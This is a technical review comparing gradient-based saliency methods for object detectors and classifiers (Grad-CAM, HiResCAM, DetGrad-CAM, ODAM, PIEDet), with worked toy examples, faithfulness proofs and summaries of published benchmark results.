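$$\sum_{i,j} D_{ij} = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{i,j} g_{k,ij} A_{k,ij} - Z\,\bar g_k \bar A_k \Big) = Z \sum_k \text{Cov}(g_k, A_k)$$

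Here Cov is the spatial covariance of a channel's gradient and activation, the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive when the gradient tends to be high where the activation is high.

For the second boat, the boat channel has a mean product of 8/5 = 1.6, a mean gradient of 0.4 and a mean activation of 1.6, so its covariance is 1.6 − 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.96. The water channel's covariance is 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.08. Five times the sum of these covariances is 5.2, which equals the difference between the element-wise map's total of 10 and the Grad-CAM map's total of 4.8.

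For cell 3, which is empty, the gradient of the boat channel is high where there is no boat. The covariances are −0.64 and −0.12, and five times their sum is −3.8. This time Grad-CAM's total of 4.8 is larger than the score of 1.

In this example, Grad-CAM underestimates a box with a boat in it and overestimates an empty one. Trained detectors may often behave similarly. A correct detection tends to have strong, useful activations near its box, which makes the covariance positive, and an empty box lacks them.

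If the gradient map is flat, as it is for a classifier that ends in global average pooling, the covariance is zero and the two maps are equal at every position. But the maps can differ even when the covariance is zero. If the water channel had a value of 2 in all five cells, its covariance with any gradient would be zero. The element-wise map would still put the water's whole contribution of 2 in cell 4, while Grad-CAM would put 0.4 in each cell. Positive and negative covariances in different channels can also cancel in the sum. The identity therefore measures how much the two totals differ, but not how much the maps differ in shape.

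### When positive and negative gradients cancel

So far all the gradients have been zero or positive. If a channel has both positive and negative gradients, averaging can remove it from the map or reverse its meaning.

Suppose the head subtracts 1.5 times the boat activation in each neighbouring cell from the score. Such a filter is plausible in a detector, which has to score the cell at an object's centre higher than the cells next to it. The boat gradient for the first boat becomes

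$$(-1.5,\ 2,\ -1.5,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Both neighbouring cells have a boat activation of zero, so the score is still 10. The element-wise map is still 2 in cell 1 and 8 in cell 2. But the mean gradient of the boat channel is now −1/5 = −0.2. Grad-CAM gives

$$-0.2 \times (0, 4, 0, 0, 4) + 0.2 \times (2, 1, 2, 2, 1) = (0.4,\ -0.6,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ -0.6)$$

After the ReLU, the map highlights open water in cells 1, 3 and 4 but neither boat, although the boat in cell 2 accounted for eight of the ten points.

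Two boats with the same score can also get opposite maps because one of them is at the edge of the image. For the boat in cell 5, the right-hand neighbour lies outside the grid, so one of the negative weights drops out. The mean becomes 0.5/5 = 0.1, and Grad-CAM marks both boats again, at 0.6.

Draelos and Carin explain that, within a single channel, Grad-CAM can keep the pattern of a feature map or flip its sign everywhere, but it cannot rescale some positions and flip others. Saha and colleagues did not measure how often positive and negative gradients cancel in YOLOv2, so it is unclear how much such cancellation contributes to the model's poor maps.

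*Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations avoid the cancellation by computing the weights from positive gradients alone, but still use the name Grad-CAM. In the example, this would return the weight of the boat channel to 2/5 = 0.4, and both boats would reappear at 1.8. The map would still not show which boat the detector had found. Two people who run "Grad-CAM" on the same box can therefore get different maps, one with only water and one with both boats.

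### Heads that use a single cell

The contrast between the two methods is greatest if a box's score depends on only one position of the feature maps. This happens at the last layer of YOLOv2's head, whose filters cover 1 × 1 positions. Leaving out the constant, the score at position p is

$$Y_p = \sum_k w_k A_k(p)$$

The gradient of channel k is w_k at p and zero everywhere else, so its mean is w_k / Z. Grad-CAM's value at any position q is then

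$$L(q) = \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_k w_k A_k(q) \right) = \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{Y_q}{Z} \right)$$

This is the detector's class score at every position, divided by a constant. It shows where else in the image the detector would have found a boat. The element-wise map has the value Y_p at p and zero elsewhere, so it marks only the cell the box came from. In the row of five cells, if the score is twice the boat activation, the Grad-CAM map is (0, 1.6, 0, 0, 1.6) for either boat, and the element-wise map for the first boat is (0, 8, 0, 0, 0).

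Neither map explains much, because Grad-CAM produces a class map of the whole image and the element-wise map only repeats the location the detector already gave. A more useful element-wise map has to be computed at an earlier layer, where the score can depend on more than one position.

Petsiuk and colleagues encountered this case when they compared D-RISE with Grad-CAM on YOLOv3. YOLOv3's final feature maps have 85 channels for every box: four coordinates, one score for whether there is an object and 80 class probabilities. They found that Grad-CAM in effect displayed only the channel that held the chosen score, and the map for one person also marked the other people.

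This version of Grad-CAM performed badly in their tests. On COCO, the highest point of its map fell inside the correct box for 52% of detections, compared with 73% for plain pixel gradients. It also had the worst deletion value of the three methods, at 0.076, and the worst insertion value, at 0.405, against 0.562 for D-RISE. The pointing score is low partly because different objects share the same map. If five people who do not overlap all get the same map, its highest point can fall on only one of them, and the other four count as misses. Petsiuk and colleagues did not test DetGrad-CAM, so these numbers don't measure its performance.

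YOLOv4 predicts 10,647 boxes, three at each position of a 13 × 13, a 26 × 26 and a 52 × 52 grid. In *YOLO – You Only Look 10647 Times*, Limberg, Harter and colleagues (2022) studied which part of the image each box depends on. They found that the last convolutional layers contained little useful information about this, because the outputs are already arranged in a grid. They then used an intermediate layer and replaced the averaged gradients with the element-wise product, which gave far more descriptive maps.

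The individual maps were still noisy, so for each grid position Limberg and colleagues chose 15 COCO images with a person there and averaged the 15 maps. The averaged maps were centred on the box's own cell. The maps for the box's horizontal position and width were wider, those for its vertical position and height were stretched vertically, and those for the class and the confidence were more concentrated in the middle.

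These results support the idea that element-wise maps keep the location of a detection, but they also show that the maps keep noise. Averaging a gradient map over positions suppresses both. Someone who wants to explain a single false detection cannot average over 15 similar images, so the clean averages of Limberg and colleagues are weak evidence of how readable one map will be.

### Brightness depends on the normalisation

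In *Explaining YOLO*, Kirchknopf, Slijepčević and colleagues (2022) used a small version of YOLOv3 to detect people, cycles, cars, trucks and trains. The model has two detection heads, each ending in a layer of 1 × 1 filters with 30 outputs. They traced a detected box back to the outputs that produced it and made separate Grad-CAM maps for its class probability and its objectness, the score for whether the box contains any object.

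For a correctly detected person in a street scene, the class map was bright mostly on people, including the detected one. The objectness map was bright wherever there might be an object. Both maps extended beyond the detected box, which Kirchknopf and colleagues attribute to YOLO's architecture. Averaging must also contribute, since the gradient at the input to a 1 × 1 filter is zero in every cell but one, and averaging discards that cell's location.

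Their main finding concerns the scaling for display, or min-max normalisation, which turns each value L into

$$\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Kirchknopf and colleagues compared three versions, which take the minimum and maximum from a single detection, all detections in an image, or all detections in a set of images.

In the five-cell example, the element-wise map is (0, 0, 0, 2, 8) for the second boat and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the empty cell 3. If each map is normalised separately, both have a peak of 1, so the empty cell looks as convincing as the boat. Normalising them together leaves the boat's peak at 1 and reduces the empty cell's to 0.125. If another image in the set had a peak of 16, normalising over the whole set would halve both values.

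Kirchknopf and colleagues report a case from the same street scene in which the detector mistook part of a red poster for a truck, apparently because of a white rectangular block of text. The objectness and class maps were both bright when normalised separately, which suggested a confident mistake. Both were much weaker when normalised over the whole set of images, and Kirchknopf and colleagues concluded that the detector had been unsure. They do not print the second pair of maps.

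The conclusion is plausible, but the map may not add much to it. Behind a 1 × 1 layer, an averaged Grad-CAM map is essentially a map of class scores. A dim map for "truck" therefore means that the truck scores were low, and the detector's output already contains those scores. Joint normalisation also cannot separate two trucks in the same image if both get the same Grad-CAM map. In the five-cell example, the boats and the empty cell have identical Grad-CAM values under all three versions.

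Brightness also depends on the choice of target. Detectors often turn a raw score into a probability p with a sigmoid function. If the target is the probability instead of the raw score, all the gradients are multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a box with a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.01 for one with 0.99. A nearly certain detection can therefore look much dimmer than a doubtful one when the maps are normalised together. Normalising each map separately would hide the difference.

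## HiResCAM: when the element-wise map is exact

Draelos and Carin applied the formula behind DetGrad-CAM to classifiers and called it HiResCAM, short for high-resolution class activation mapping. They present the problem with averaged gradients as a new discovery and do not cite Saha and colleagues, who had identified the same problem in detectors a year earlier. They add a proof that, for one family of networks, the element-wise map decomposes the class score exactly.

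### Networks with one linear layer

In this family, a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. The layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position, so the score for a class is

$$Y = b + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w_{k,ij}\, A_{k,ij}$$

where b is the bias. Each activation appears once, multiplied by its own weight, so the gradient is that weight:

$$\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,ij}} = w_{k,ij} \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad L_{ij} = \sum_k w_{k,ij}\, A_{k,ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} L_{ij} = Y - b$$

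The products in the map are the ones the network itself adds up to get the score. HiResCAM only groups them by position.

Suppose the two-dog photograph goes through such a network, and the dogs in its training photographs were mostly near the top. The weights of the fur channel might then be 0.2 in the top row, 0.1 in the middle row and 0 in the bottom row. Leaving out the grass channel, the two maps are

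$$\text{HiResCAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

With a bias of 0.5, the score is 1.8, and the HiResCAM map sums to the remaining 1.3. The second dog contributed nothing to the score, but Grad-CAM applies the mean weight of 0.1 everywhere and so still shows the dog at 80% of the peak.

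Each value in the HiResCAM map is also the amount by which the score would fall if the activation at that position were set to zero. For the top left activation, that amount is exactly 1.0. Blanking the top left patch of the photograph may change the score by a different amount, because those pixels also affect neighbouring positions of the feature map.

Draelos and Carin compare the map to a linear regression, where the coefficients describe the model in general and the products of coefficients and inputs explain a single prediction. They consider the missing bias harmless because it is the same for every image. But the breakdown is no longer exact after the ReLU and the scaling for display.

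Few standard networks both meet the proof's conditions and give different maps under HiResCAM and Grad-CAM. The two methods give identical maps for networks with average pooling, and the proof does not apply to AlexNet and VGG because they have too many fully connected layers.

### Where the proof stops

Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, or for maps made at an earlier layer. The difficulty is the non-linear functions between the layers. Take two positions with activations a₁ = a₂ = 2 and a score of

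$$Y = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 3) = 1$$

The gradient is 1 at both positions, so the element-wise map has a 2 at each. These values add up to 4, but the score is only 1 because of the constant −3. Setting either activation to zero lowers the score by 1, not 2. The bias of a final layer can be ignored because it is the same for every image, but this constant affects the score only when the sum of the activations exceeds 3.

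A map can also miss evidence entirely. Suppose the score levels off once there is enough of it:

$$Y = 3 - \text{ReLU}(3 - a_1 - a_2) = 3$$

When both activations are 2, a small change to either doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank, even though setting both to zero would reduce the score from 3 to 0.

A weaker guarantee holds for any number of layers. If a feature-map position has no connection to the score, its gradient is zero, and so is its value in the element-wise map. Grad-CAM does not guarantee this, because it averages gradients across positions and can therefore give an unconnected position a non-zero value. But a zero in the element-wise map does not prove that the position was unimportant, and the size of a non-zero value may be wrong.

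For detectors, the full proof applies mostly at layers where the map is least useful. The map at YOLOv2's final 1 × 1 layer is exact, but it marks only the box's own cell. A map made where the feature maps enter the detection head can show some of the surroundings, but the proof doesn't cover it because there are non-linear functions between that layer and the score. The proof also doesn't cover the second stage of Faster R-CNN, which has fully connected layers. DetGrad-CAM maps at these more useful layers have only the weaker guarantee.

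### Experiments on PASCAL VOC

To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin had to build networks in which the methods' maps could differ. For ResNet-34v and DenseNet-121v, they took the convolutional layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, left out the average pooling, and added a convolutional layer with 512 feature maps followed by one linear layer. They trained both networks on 7,087 images with whole-image labels and ran the tests on the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC 2012.

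The first test measured the Euclidean distance between each map and the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for all 20 classes in both networks. Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, with both extremes in ResNet-34v.

According to the proof, the HiResCAM map shows exactly the locations the network used, so the test compared HiResCAM with itself and had to give distances of zero. The Grad-CAM distances are informative, because the two maps would have been nearly equal if the trained weights had hardly varied between positions. The gap was widest for airplanes, birds, cats and dogs. But the distances have no natural scale, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of 3.03 would change how anyone reads a map.

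Draelos and Carin show examples of chest CT scans in which a network had predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often the two methods disagree this way.

Draelos and Carin asked online workers to compare the maps from ResNet-34v side by side, without saying which method had made which. For each of 250 image-class pairs, five workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object. They could also call the two maps similar. In total, 42 people made 3,750 judgements.

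More workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight than HiResCAM's as the smoother one for all 20 classes, the bigger one for 16 and the one more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. For potted plants, they chose Grad-CAM's in 22% and HiResCAM's in 68%. In one example of a potted plant, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM showed that the network had also used other parts of the image.

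The third comparison was weakly supervised segmentation. Draelos and Carin applied a threshold to each map to get an outline, choosing the best threshold for every combination of method, class and network. Grad-CAM had a higher mean IoU than HiResCAM in ResNet-34v (31.8% against 29.1%) and DenseNet-121v (29.4% against 28.9%). The DenseNet-121v result is close to a draw, as Grad-CAM scored higher on 11 classes and HiResCAM on nine.

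Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM's maps extend beyond the locations the network used, and so happen to cover more of the object. This fits the workers' answers. It also means that Grad-CAM can outline an object better than HiResCAM even though it explains the network's output less accurately.

### Overlap with the object

Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a classifier recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map marks the tracks and overlaps poorly with the train. A high IoU is evidence of a good map only if the network used the object, and people make saliency maps because they don't know whether it did. Asking people how well a map fits an object has the same flaw, so the workers' answers about focus cannot show which map is more faithful.

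Draelos and Carin argue that overlap can instead be used to study the network, provided the map comes from a method with a proof. From the low IoU of the HiResCAM maps, they infer that their two networks made some use of the background and of related objects. But low IoU does not establish this, because classifiers also tend to focus on small, distinctive parts of objects, as they note. If a map covers only a cat's face, and the face is a quarter of the cat, the IoU is 25% even though none of the map lies on the background. The share of the map that falls outside the object would better distinguish the use of context from a focus on part of the object.

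Draelos and Carin claim that only a proof can show that a method is faithful to a given type of network. This is too strict, since taken literally it would leave no way to support a map for most detectors. Deletion and insertion tests do not assume that the network used the object. They can't confirm every value in a map, but they can show that a map ranks the wrong regions first.

Researchers can also build a network for which part of the right answer is known. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a version of VGG-16 that could not use the bottom of an image. Its feature maps had 14 × 14 positions, and the researchers fixed the weights from the lowest nine rows at zero in the first of three fully connected layers. The receptive fields of the remaining rows extend into the lower part of the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows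 of pixels had no effect on the score. The network still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

The test used two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. One set combined parts of real photographs and the other came from an image generator. Each map's score was the strength of its part in the unseen region as a percentage of the strength of the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on the first set and 21.6 on the second. HiResCAM scored 0.0 on both. The other six methods, which all give each channel a single weight, scored between 18.5 and 55.8.

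This is strong evidence against Grad-CAM, and it required no proof about the network's three fully connected layers. HiResCAM's zero is less convincing because it follows from the weaker guarantee: the lower weights are zero, so the gradients there are zero too. The test cannot show whether HiResCAM divided the score correctly within the part of the image the network used.

The same experiment shows that reading feature-map positions as pixels can be misleading. HiResCAM's enlarged map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but the region that could not affect the score covered only 24%. The pixels in between, more than a third of the image, could still affect the score because they lay in the receptive fields of positions higher up. Someone who relied on the map would wrongly conclude that they could not. In a detector, this error could hide the use of context just outside a box.

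### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the image. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. In both cases, a map that depends on what the original network learned should change substantially.

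Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, gave mixed results. In its map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network. The ranking of pixels also stayed similar if they ignored the signs of the values, but with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

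Draelos and Carin count this as a failure, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists gradient times input as passing both checks. The disagreement matters for HiResCAM because applying HiResCAM to the image itself would be the same as gradient times input.

Adebayo and colleagues attribute the persistent outline to multiplying the gradients by the image. The image's own structure can dominate the product, especially if much of the image is zero. For a handwritten digit on a black background, the product is zero across the background whatever the gradients are.

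Draelos and Carin reply that HiResCAM does not multiply by the raw image. That is true, but it does multiply by feature maps, which can also contain many zeros. The fur channel of the two-dog photograph is zero at four of its nine positions, and no final-layer weights could make it contribute there. A real network has hundreds of channels, so they are less likely to all be zero at the same position, and randomising its convolutional layers also changes the feature maps. HiResCAM could therefore plausibly pass the checks, but Draelos and Carin did not run them on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists HiResCAM as passing the check with random weights and has no entry for shuffled labels. It also warns that results depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

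The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that randomisation checks conflict with completeness, the requirement that a map's values add up to the score. For example, if a linear model's score is the sum of w_i x_i over the pixels, the products w_i x_i are the exact breakdown, even if the weights w_i are random. With random weights, the map will resemble a noisy version of the picture, which looks like a failure although it correctly describes what the model computed. HiResCAM's proof establishes this kind of completeness, so a poor result on a randomisation check would not refute the proof.

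Passing the sanity check is also weak evidence, because Grad-CAM passed and still highlighted areas that the network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use. Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how change is measured. On structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, its maps changed as little as those of the two methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task as well, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the check.

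For detectors, the choice of network may matter more than the choice of saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of three detectors and scored how much the maps changed on 15 COCO images. They tested Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients (related to gradient times input) and a smoothed version of each. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1, partly because the randomised network produced a checkerboard pattern.

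They did not test Grad-CAM or an element-wise map of a detector's feature maps. They also assume, in one of their criteria, that a trained detector's map should stay on the object in the box unless context misleads the detector. Draelos and Carin object to this assumption.

### Maps computed after the prediction

Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *PIEDet*: a map computed after a detector has finished plays no part in the prediction, so nothing in the design guarantees that the map is faithful. They instead propose a detector that produces its explanation while it classifies.

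PIEDet learns a prototype for each class, a list of numbers that represents the class's typical features. At every position, it compares the local features z with the prototype p for class k:

$$a_{k,ij} = \langle z_{ij}, p_k \rangle + b_k$$

Here the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A sigmoid function turns the sum into a class response between 0 and 1. PIEDet works on three grids of different sizes, and it enlarges and averages their responses for the class to produce its explanation.

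HiResCAM shows that the objection to maps computed after the prediction is too broad. For a network with one linear layer, the HiResCAM map contains the terms the network added up to get the score. The same is true inside PIEDet. The comparison with a prototype is linear in z, so gradient times activation at that layer gives a_{k,ij} − b_k, the number PIEDet used. Whether a map's values are terms in the score matters more than when the map is computed. For most detection heads, there is no proof that they are, so the objection holds for those heads.

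PIEDet's guarantee is also limited. Its map shows how strongly each position matched a class, much like Grad-CAM's map in a head that uses a single cell. It does not trace the features z back to the pixels that produced them, and it gives one map per class instead of one per box. Training rewards responses inside the annotated boxes and penalises them elsewhere. A map that stays on the objects is therefore partly due to training, and the features at those positions may still contain information about the context.

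Deletion and insertion tests show no clear advantage in faithfulness for PIEDet. Xiang and colleagues compared it with other methods on three datasets of dark or hazy images, measuring the effects on both class confidence and box position. ODAM, which computes its maps after the prediction, did better than PIEDet on all four measures on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs, and in nine of 12 comparisons across the three datasets. These tests used one PIEDet map for all the well-detected objects of a class in an image, so they did not test whether the map could distinguish objects of the same class, such as two dogs. PIEDet used about 1 GB of memory on ExDark, compared with more than 9 GB for ODAM.

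## ODAM: separate maps for each box, its class and its edges

ODAM (gradient-weighted Object Detector Activation Maps) multiplies gradients and activations position by position, as DetGrad-CAM does, but blurs each gradient map first. Zhao and Chan used it to explain the edges of a box as well as its class. They also ran the kind of measurements missing from the work on DetGrad-CAM.

### Smoothing the gradients

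ODAM rests on the assumption that any number a detector predicts for a box is a weighted sum of feature-map values, with a separate weight for every position of every channel. This is exactly true of the networks in HiResCAM's proof, but only roughly true of most detection heads. Zhao and Chan estimate the weights by smoothing the gradient maps:

$$L = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \Phi\!\left(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_k}\right) \odot A_k \right)$$

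The smoothing operation Φ replaces each entry of a gradient map with a Gaussian-weighted average of the entries around it, so nearer entries count more. The Gaussian is wider when the predicted object is larger on the feature map, so ODAM blurs the gradients more for a bus than for a bottle.

Gradients often jump between neighbouring positions, which makes an element-wise map speckled with noise. Smoothing averages over a small area, which suppresses these jumps but keeps the rough location.

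The row of five cells shows what this can cost. Move the second boat from cell 5 to cell 3, right beside the first. The boat channel is now (0, 4, 4, 0, 0), the water channel is (2, 1, 1, 2, 2), and the first boat's box still scores 2 × 4 + 2 = 10. With smoothing weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, a small stand-in for a Gaussian, the boat gradient changes from (0, 2, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0), and the water gradient from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) to (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0, 0). The maps for the first boat are then

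$$\text{element-wise: } (2,\ 8,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0) \qquad \text{smoothed: } (1,\ 4.25,\ 2,\ 0,\ 0)$$

The second boat now appears at 47% of the peak, although it had no effect on the score. The smoothed values also add up to 7.25 instead of 10. So smoothing removes even the weaker guarantee of element-wise maps, that a position with no connection to the score gets zero.

Smoothing can also cancel real evidence. If the second boat is back in cell 5 and the head again subtracts 1.5 times the boat activation in each neighbouring cell, the boat gradient is (−1.5, 2, −1.5, 0, 0). Smoothing reduces the middle value from 2 to 0.25, and the map changes from (2, 8, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1.25, 0, 0, 0). The water beside the boat then looks almost as important as the boat.

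ODAM would be DetGrad-CAM if Φ left the gradients unchanged, and Grad-CAM if Φ averaged them evenly over the whole grid. A wider blur therefore brings back more of Grad-CAM's problem. Zhao and Chan's comparisons do not include an unsmoothed version, so it is hard to tell how well their choice works.

### Maps for the edges of a box

FCOS, the one-stage detector in most of these tests, describes a box by the distances from a central point to its left, top, right and bottom edges. To explain the right edge, ODAM uses the distance to that edge as the target Y instead of the class score. Positive values in the map then mark areas that moved the edge outwards. The ReLU removes negative values, so the map doesn't show what moved the edge inwards.

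Suppose a detector places the right edge of a boat's box 1.5 cells from the centre, with the bow contributing 2 and the open water beyond it contributing −0.5. The map shows only the bow. Reversing the sign of the gradients gives a map of the water instead. The meaning of the sign depends on how the detector describes the box. If it predicted the left edge as an image coordinate instead of a distance from the centre, a positive contribution would move that edge to the right and shrink the box.

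To find out which version helps most, Zhao and Chan asked ten people to rank four kinds of edge map for 20 predicted edges. Maps of outward evidence ranked first, with an average rank of 2.06, and maps of inward evidence ranked last, with 3.01. Maps that combined both directions fell in between. Outward evidence tends to lie at the object's extremities and inward evidence further inside, so people may have preferred maps that were bright near the predicted edge.

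Zhao and Chan conclude from many such examples that FCOS relies on the central part of an object to predict its class and on the object's extent to predict the box edges. *ODSmoothGrad* also makes separate maps for the class and the four edges, and suggests they are useful when a predicted box has shifted away from the annotated one.

Zhao and Chan use edge maps to study why a detector misplaces the edge of a box. In two examples, FCOS found a surfboard but put the right edge of its box in the wrong place. The map for that edge highlighted a person's leg in one example and the sea horizon in the other. Class maps can point to labelling mistakes in the same way. In one photograph, the detector correctly found a bed but also reported a bench, and the map for "bench" highlighted only the metal frame at the end of the bed. In another, it reported a motorcycle where a person was fixing a wheel,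 and the map included parts of two motorcycles parked nearby.

The motorcycle example shows that ODAM can highlight context outside the box. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a few selected images. Zhao and Chan do not report covering the leg or the parked motorcycles to check whether the error disappeared.

### Tests against Grad-CAM and D-RISE

The main tests used FCOS on COCO and on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs with an average of 22.6 people each. Zhao and Chan explained each box's confidence score using the feature maps from the layers just before the detection head. For COCO, the table shows deletion, insertion, the pointing game, the share of energy inside the annotated box and two other measures.

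| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion | Mask overlap | Pointing game, % | Energy share, % | Leakage, % (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 0.039 | 26.7 | 20.7 | 77.0 |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 0.157 | 82.6 | 17.4 | 71.0 |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 0.163 | 91.9 | 73.1 | 34.8 |
| ODAM after ODAM-Train | 74.45 | 46.66 | 0.143 | 93.3 | 79.6 | 34.1 |

ODAM beats Grad-CAM by a wide margin on every measure. Much of the gap in deletion probably arises because ODAM highlights the right object. If Grad-CAM's map for one person is just as bright on four others, deletion removes parts of all five, and the target's score falls slowly. Grad-CAM++ does no better than Grad-CAM, with a deletion value of 92.52 and a pointing score of 26.6%.

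D-RISE is a harder comparison because it also explains individual boxes, by hiding random parts of the image and measuring how the detections change. ODAM leads it by only 0.67 points in deletion but by about seven in insertion. The two methods therefore pick fairly similar regions to remove first, but far more of ODAM's map lies inside the box.

Leakage, which Zhao and Chan call the object discrimination index, measures how much of a map falls on the wrong objects, ignoring the background. If a map has 6 on the target, 3 on other objects and 11 on the background, its leakage is 3/9, or 33%. Where two boxes overlap, evidence on the target can count as leakage because it also lies inside the other box. Measuring with object outlines instead of boxes lowered ODAM's leakage on COCO from 34.8% to 19.5%, but Grad-CAM's only from 77.0% to 72.7%.

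On CrowdHuman, leakage measured with boxes was 56.9% for ODAM and 91.4% for Grad-CAM. Overlapping boxes must account for some of ODAM's leakage, since the highest point of its map fell inside the correct person's box 95.5% of the time.

A region can matter to several objects even when leakage is low. *Explaining Object Detection Through Difference Map* (2025) argues that instance-specific maps usually leave out how important a pixel is to the other objects in the scene. If the predicted boxes for two boats both depend on the water between the boats, each map can highlight that water without showing that it also mattered to the other box.

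The COCO tests also cover only easy cases, because Zhao and Chan explained only objects whose predicted box had an IoU above 0.9 with the annotation. The results therefore provide little evidence about maps for false or badly placed detections, which are often the ones people want explained.

To check whether ODAM depends on what the detector learned, Zhao and Chan compared ODAM's maps for a trained detector with its maps for one with random weights. Both the predictions and the maps changed completely. This is weak evidence, because a random detector also produces different boxes, so the two maps do not explain the same target.

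An additional test on PASCAL VOC with Faster R-CNN compared ODAM with BBAM, which optimises a mask for each detection and tends to mark a few key points. For a horse, BBAM marked only the ears and mouth, while ODAM marked most of the head. ODAM had a slightly better deletion value (26.0 against 27.5) and a clearly better insertion value (58.0 against 48.7). Grad-CAM's pointing score was 63.1%, much higher than on COCO. This test used only the highest-scoring detection in each image, so there may have been fewer similar objects for Grad-CAM to confuse.

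ODAM is much faster than D-RISE and BBAM. Zhao and Chan report that it takes about 2 milliseconds to produce a map, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about three minutes per image. These times are not quite comparable, because one run of D-RISE can produce maps for all the boxes in an image. The 2 milliseconds also appear to exclude the time needed to run the detector. In the comparison with BBAM, which included that step and used an older graphics card, ODAM took 0.21 seconds per prediction and BBAM took 81.32.

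### User studies

Zhao and Chan ran two studies of trust. In the first, 40 people compared maps from four methods for 120 correctly detected objects, ranking them by how reasonably they explained each detection. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the 1,200 rankings and D-RISE in 35.1%, while Grad-CAM came last in 52.7%. The participants could not tell from the picture and the maps what the detector had used, so the study measures how convincing the maps are.

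The second study compared ODAM maps from two versions of FCOS, with mAPs of 36.6 and 42.3. People found the better detector's map more trustworthy in 38.2% of answers and the weaker one's in 28.6%, and they saw no difference in the other third or so. Looking at ODAM maps is therefore a poor way to judge which detector is better.

Another study tested whether people could tell from a map which person in a crowd the detector had found. They saw the photograph with the map and drew a box around their choice, and a marker who did not know which method had made the map judged whether the box was correct. The study used 150 photographs for each method. People were right 94.0% of the time with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM. They were also less confident with Grad-CAM, averaging 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.6 for ODAM.

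This is the best evidence that ODAM shows which object a detector found. It doesn't show why the detector found it, because a dot in the middle of the predicted box would have worked just as well. On CrowdHuman, the highest point of D-RISE's maps fell inside the correct box only 1.5% of the time, yet people identified the correct person from those maps in most cases. Zhao and Chan attribute the low pointing score to the dataset's single category, which makes class probabilities less useful for matching boxes, but that doesn't explain why people did so much better.

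### ODAM-Train and the cost of separating objects

In crowds, an ODAM map for one person can still spread onto the neighbours. ODAM-Train is a way of training the detector so that this happens less. During training, it makes a map for every box that the detector has matched to an annotated object, and picks the best box for each object. It then compares that box's map h with another map h′ by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the maps have the same shape and 0 if they do not overlap. Two extra losses apply:

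$$\ell_{\text{con}} = -\log \cos(h, h') \ \text{ for the same object}, \qquad \ell_{\text{sep}} = -\log\big(1 - \cos(h, h')\big) \ \text{ for different objects}$$

The consistency loss is low when boxes on the same object have similar maps, and the separation loss is low when boxes on different objects have different maps. Zhao and Chan sum both losses, divide by the number of pairs and add the result to the detector's usual loss.

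For the two boats in cells 2 and 3, the smoothed maps are (1, 4.25, 2, 0, 0) and (0.5, 2.5, 4.25, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0.82, so the separation loss is −log(0.18), or about 1.7. Without smoothing, the maps would be (2, 8, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 8, 0, 0), with a similarity of 0.12 and a loss of 0.13. Some of the overlap that ODAM-Train penalises may therefore come from ODAM's smoothing rather than from the detector.

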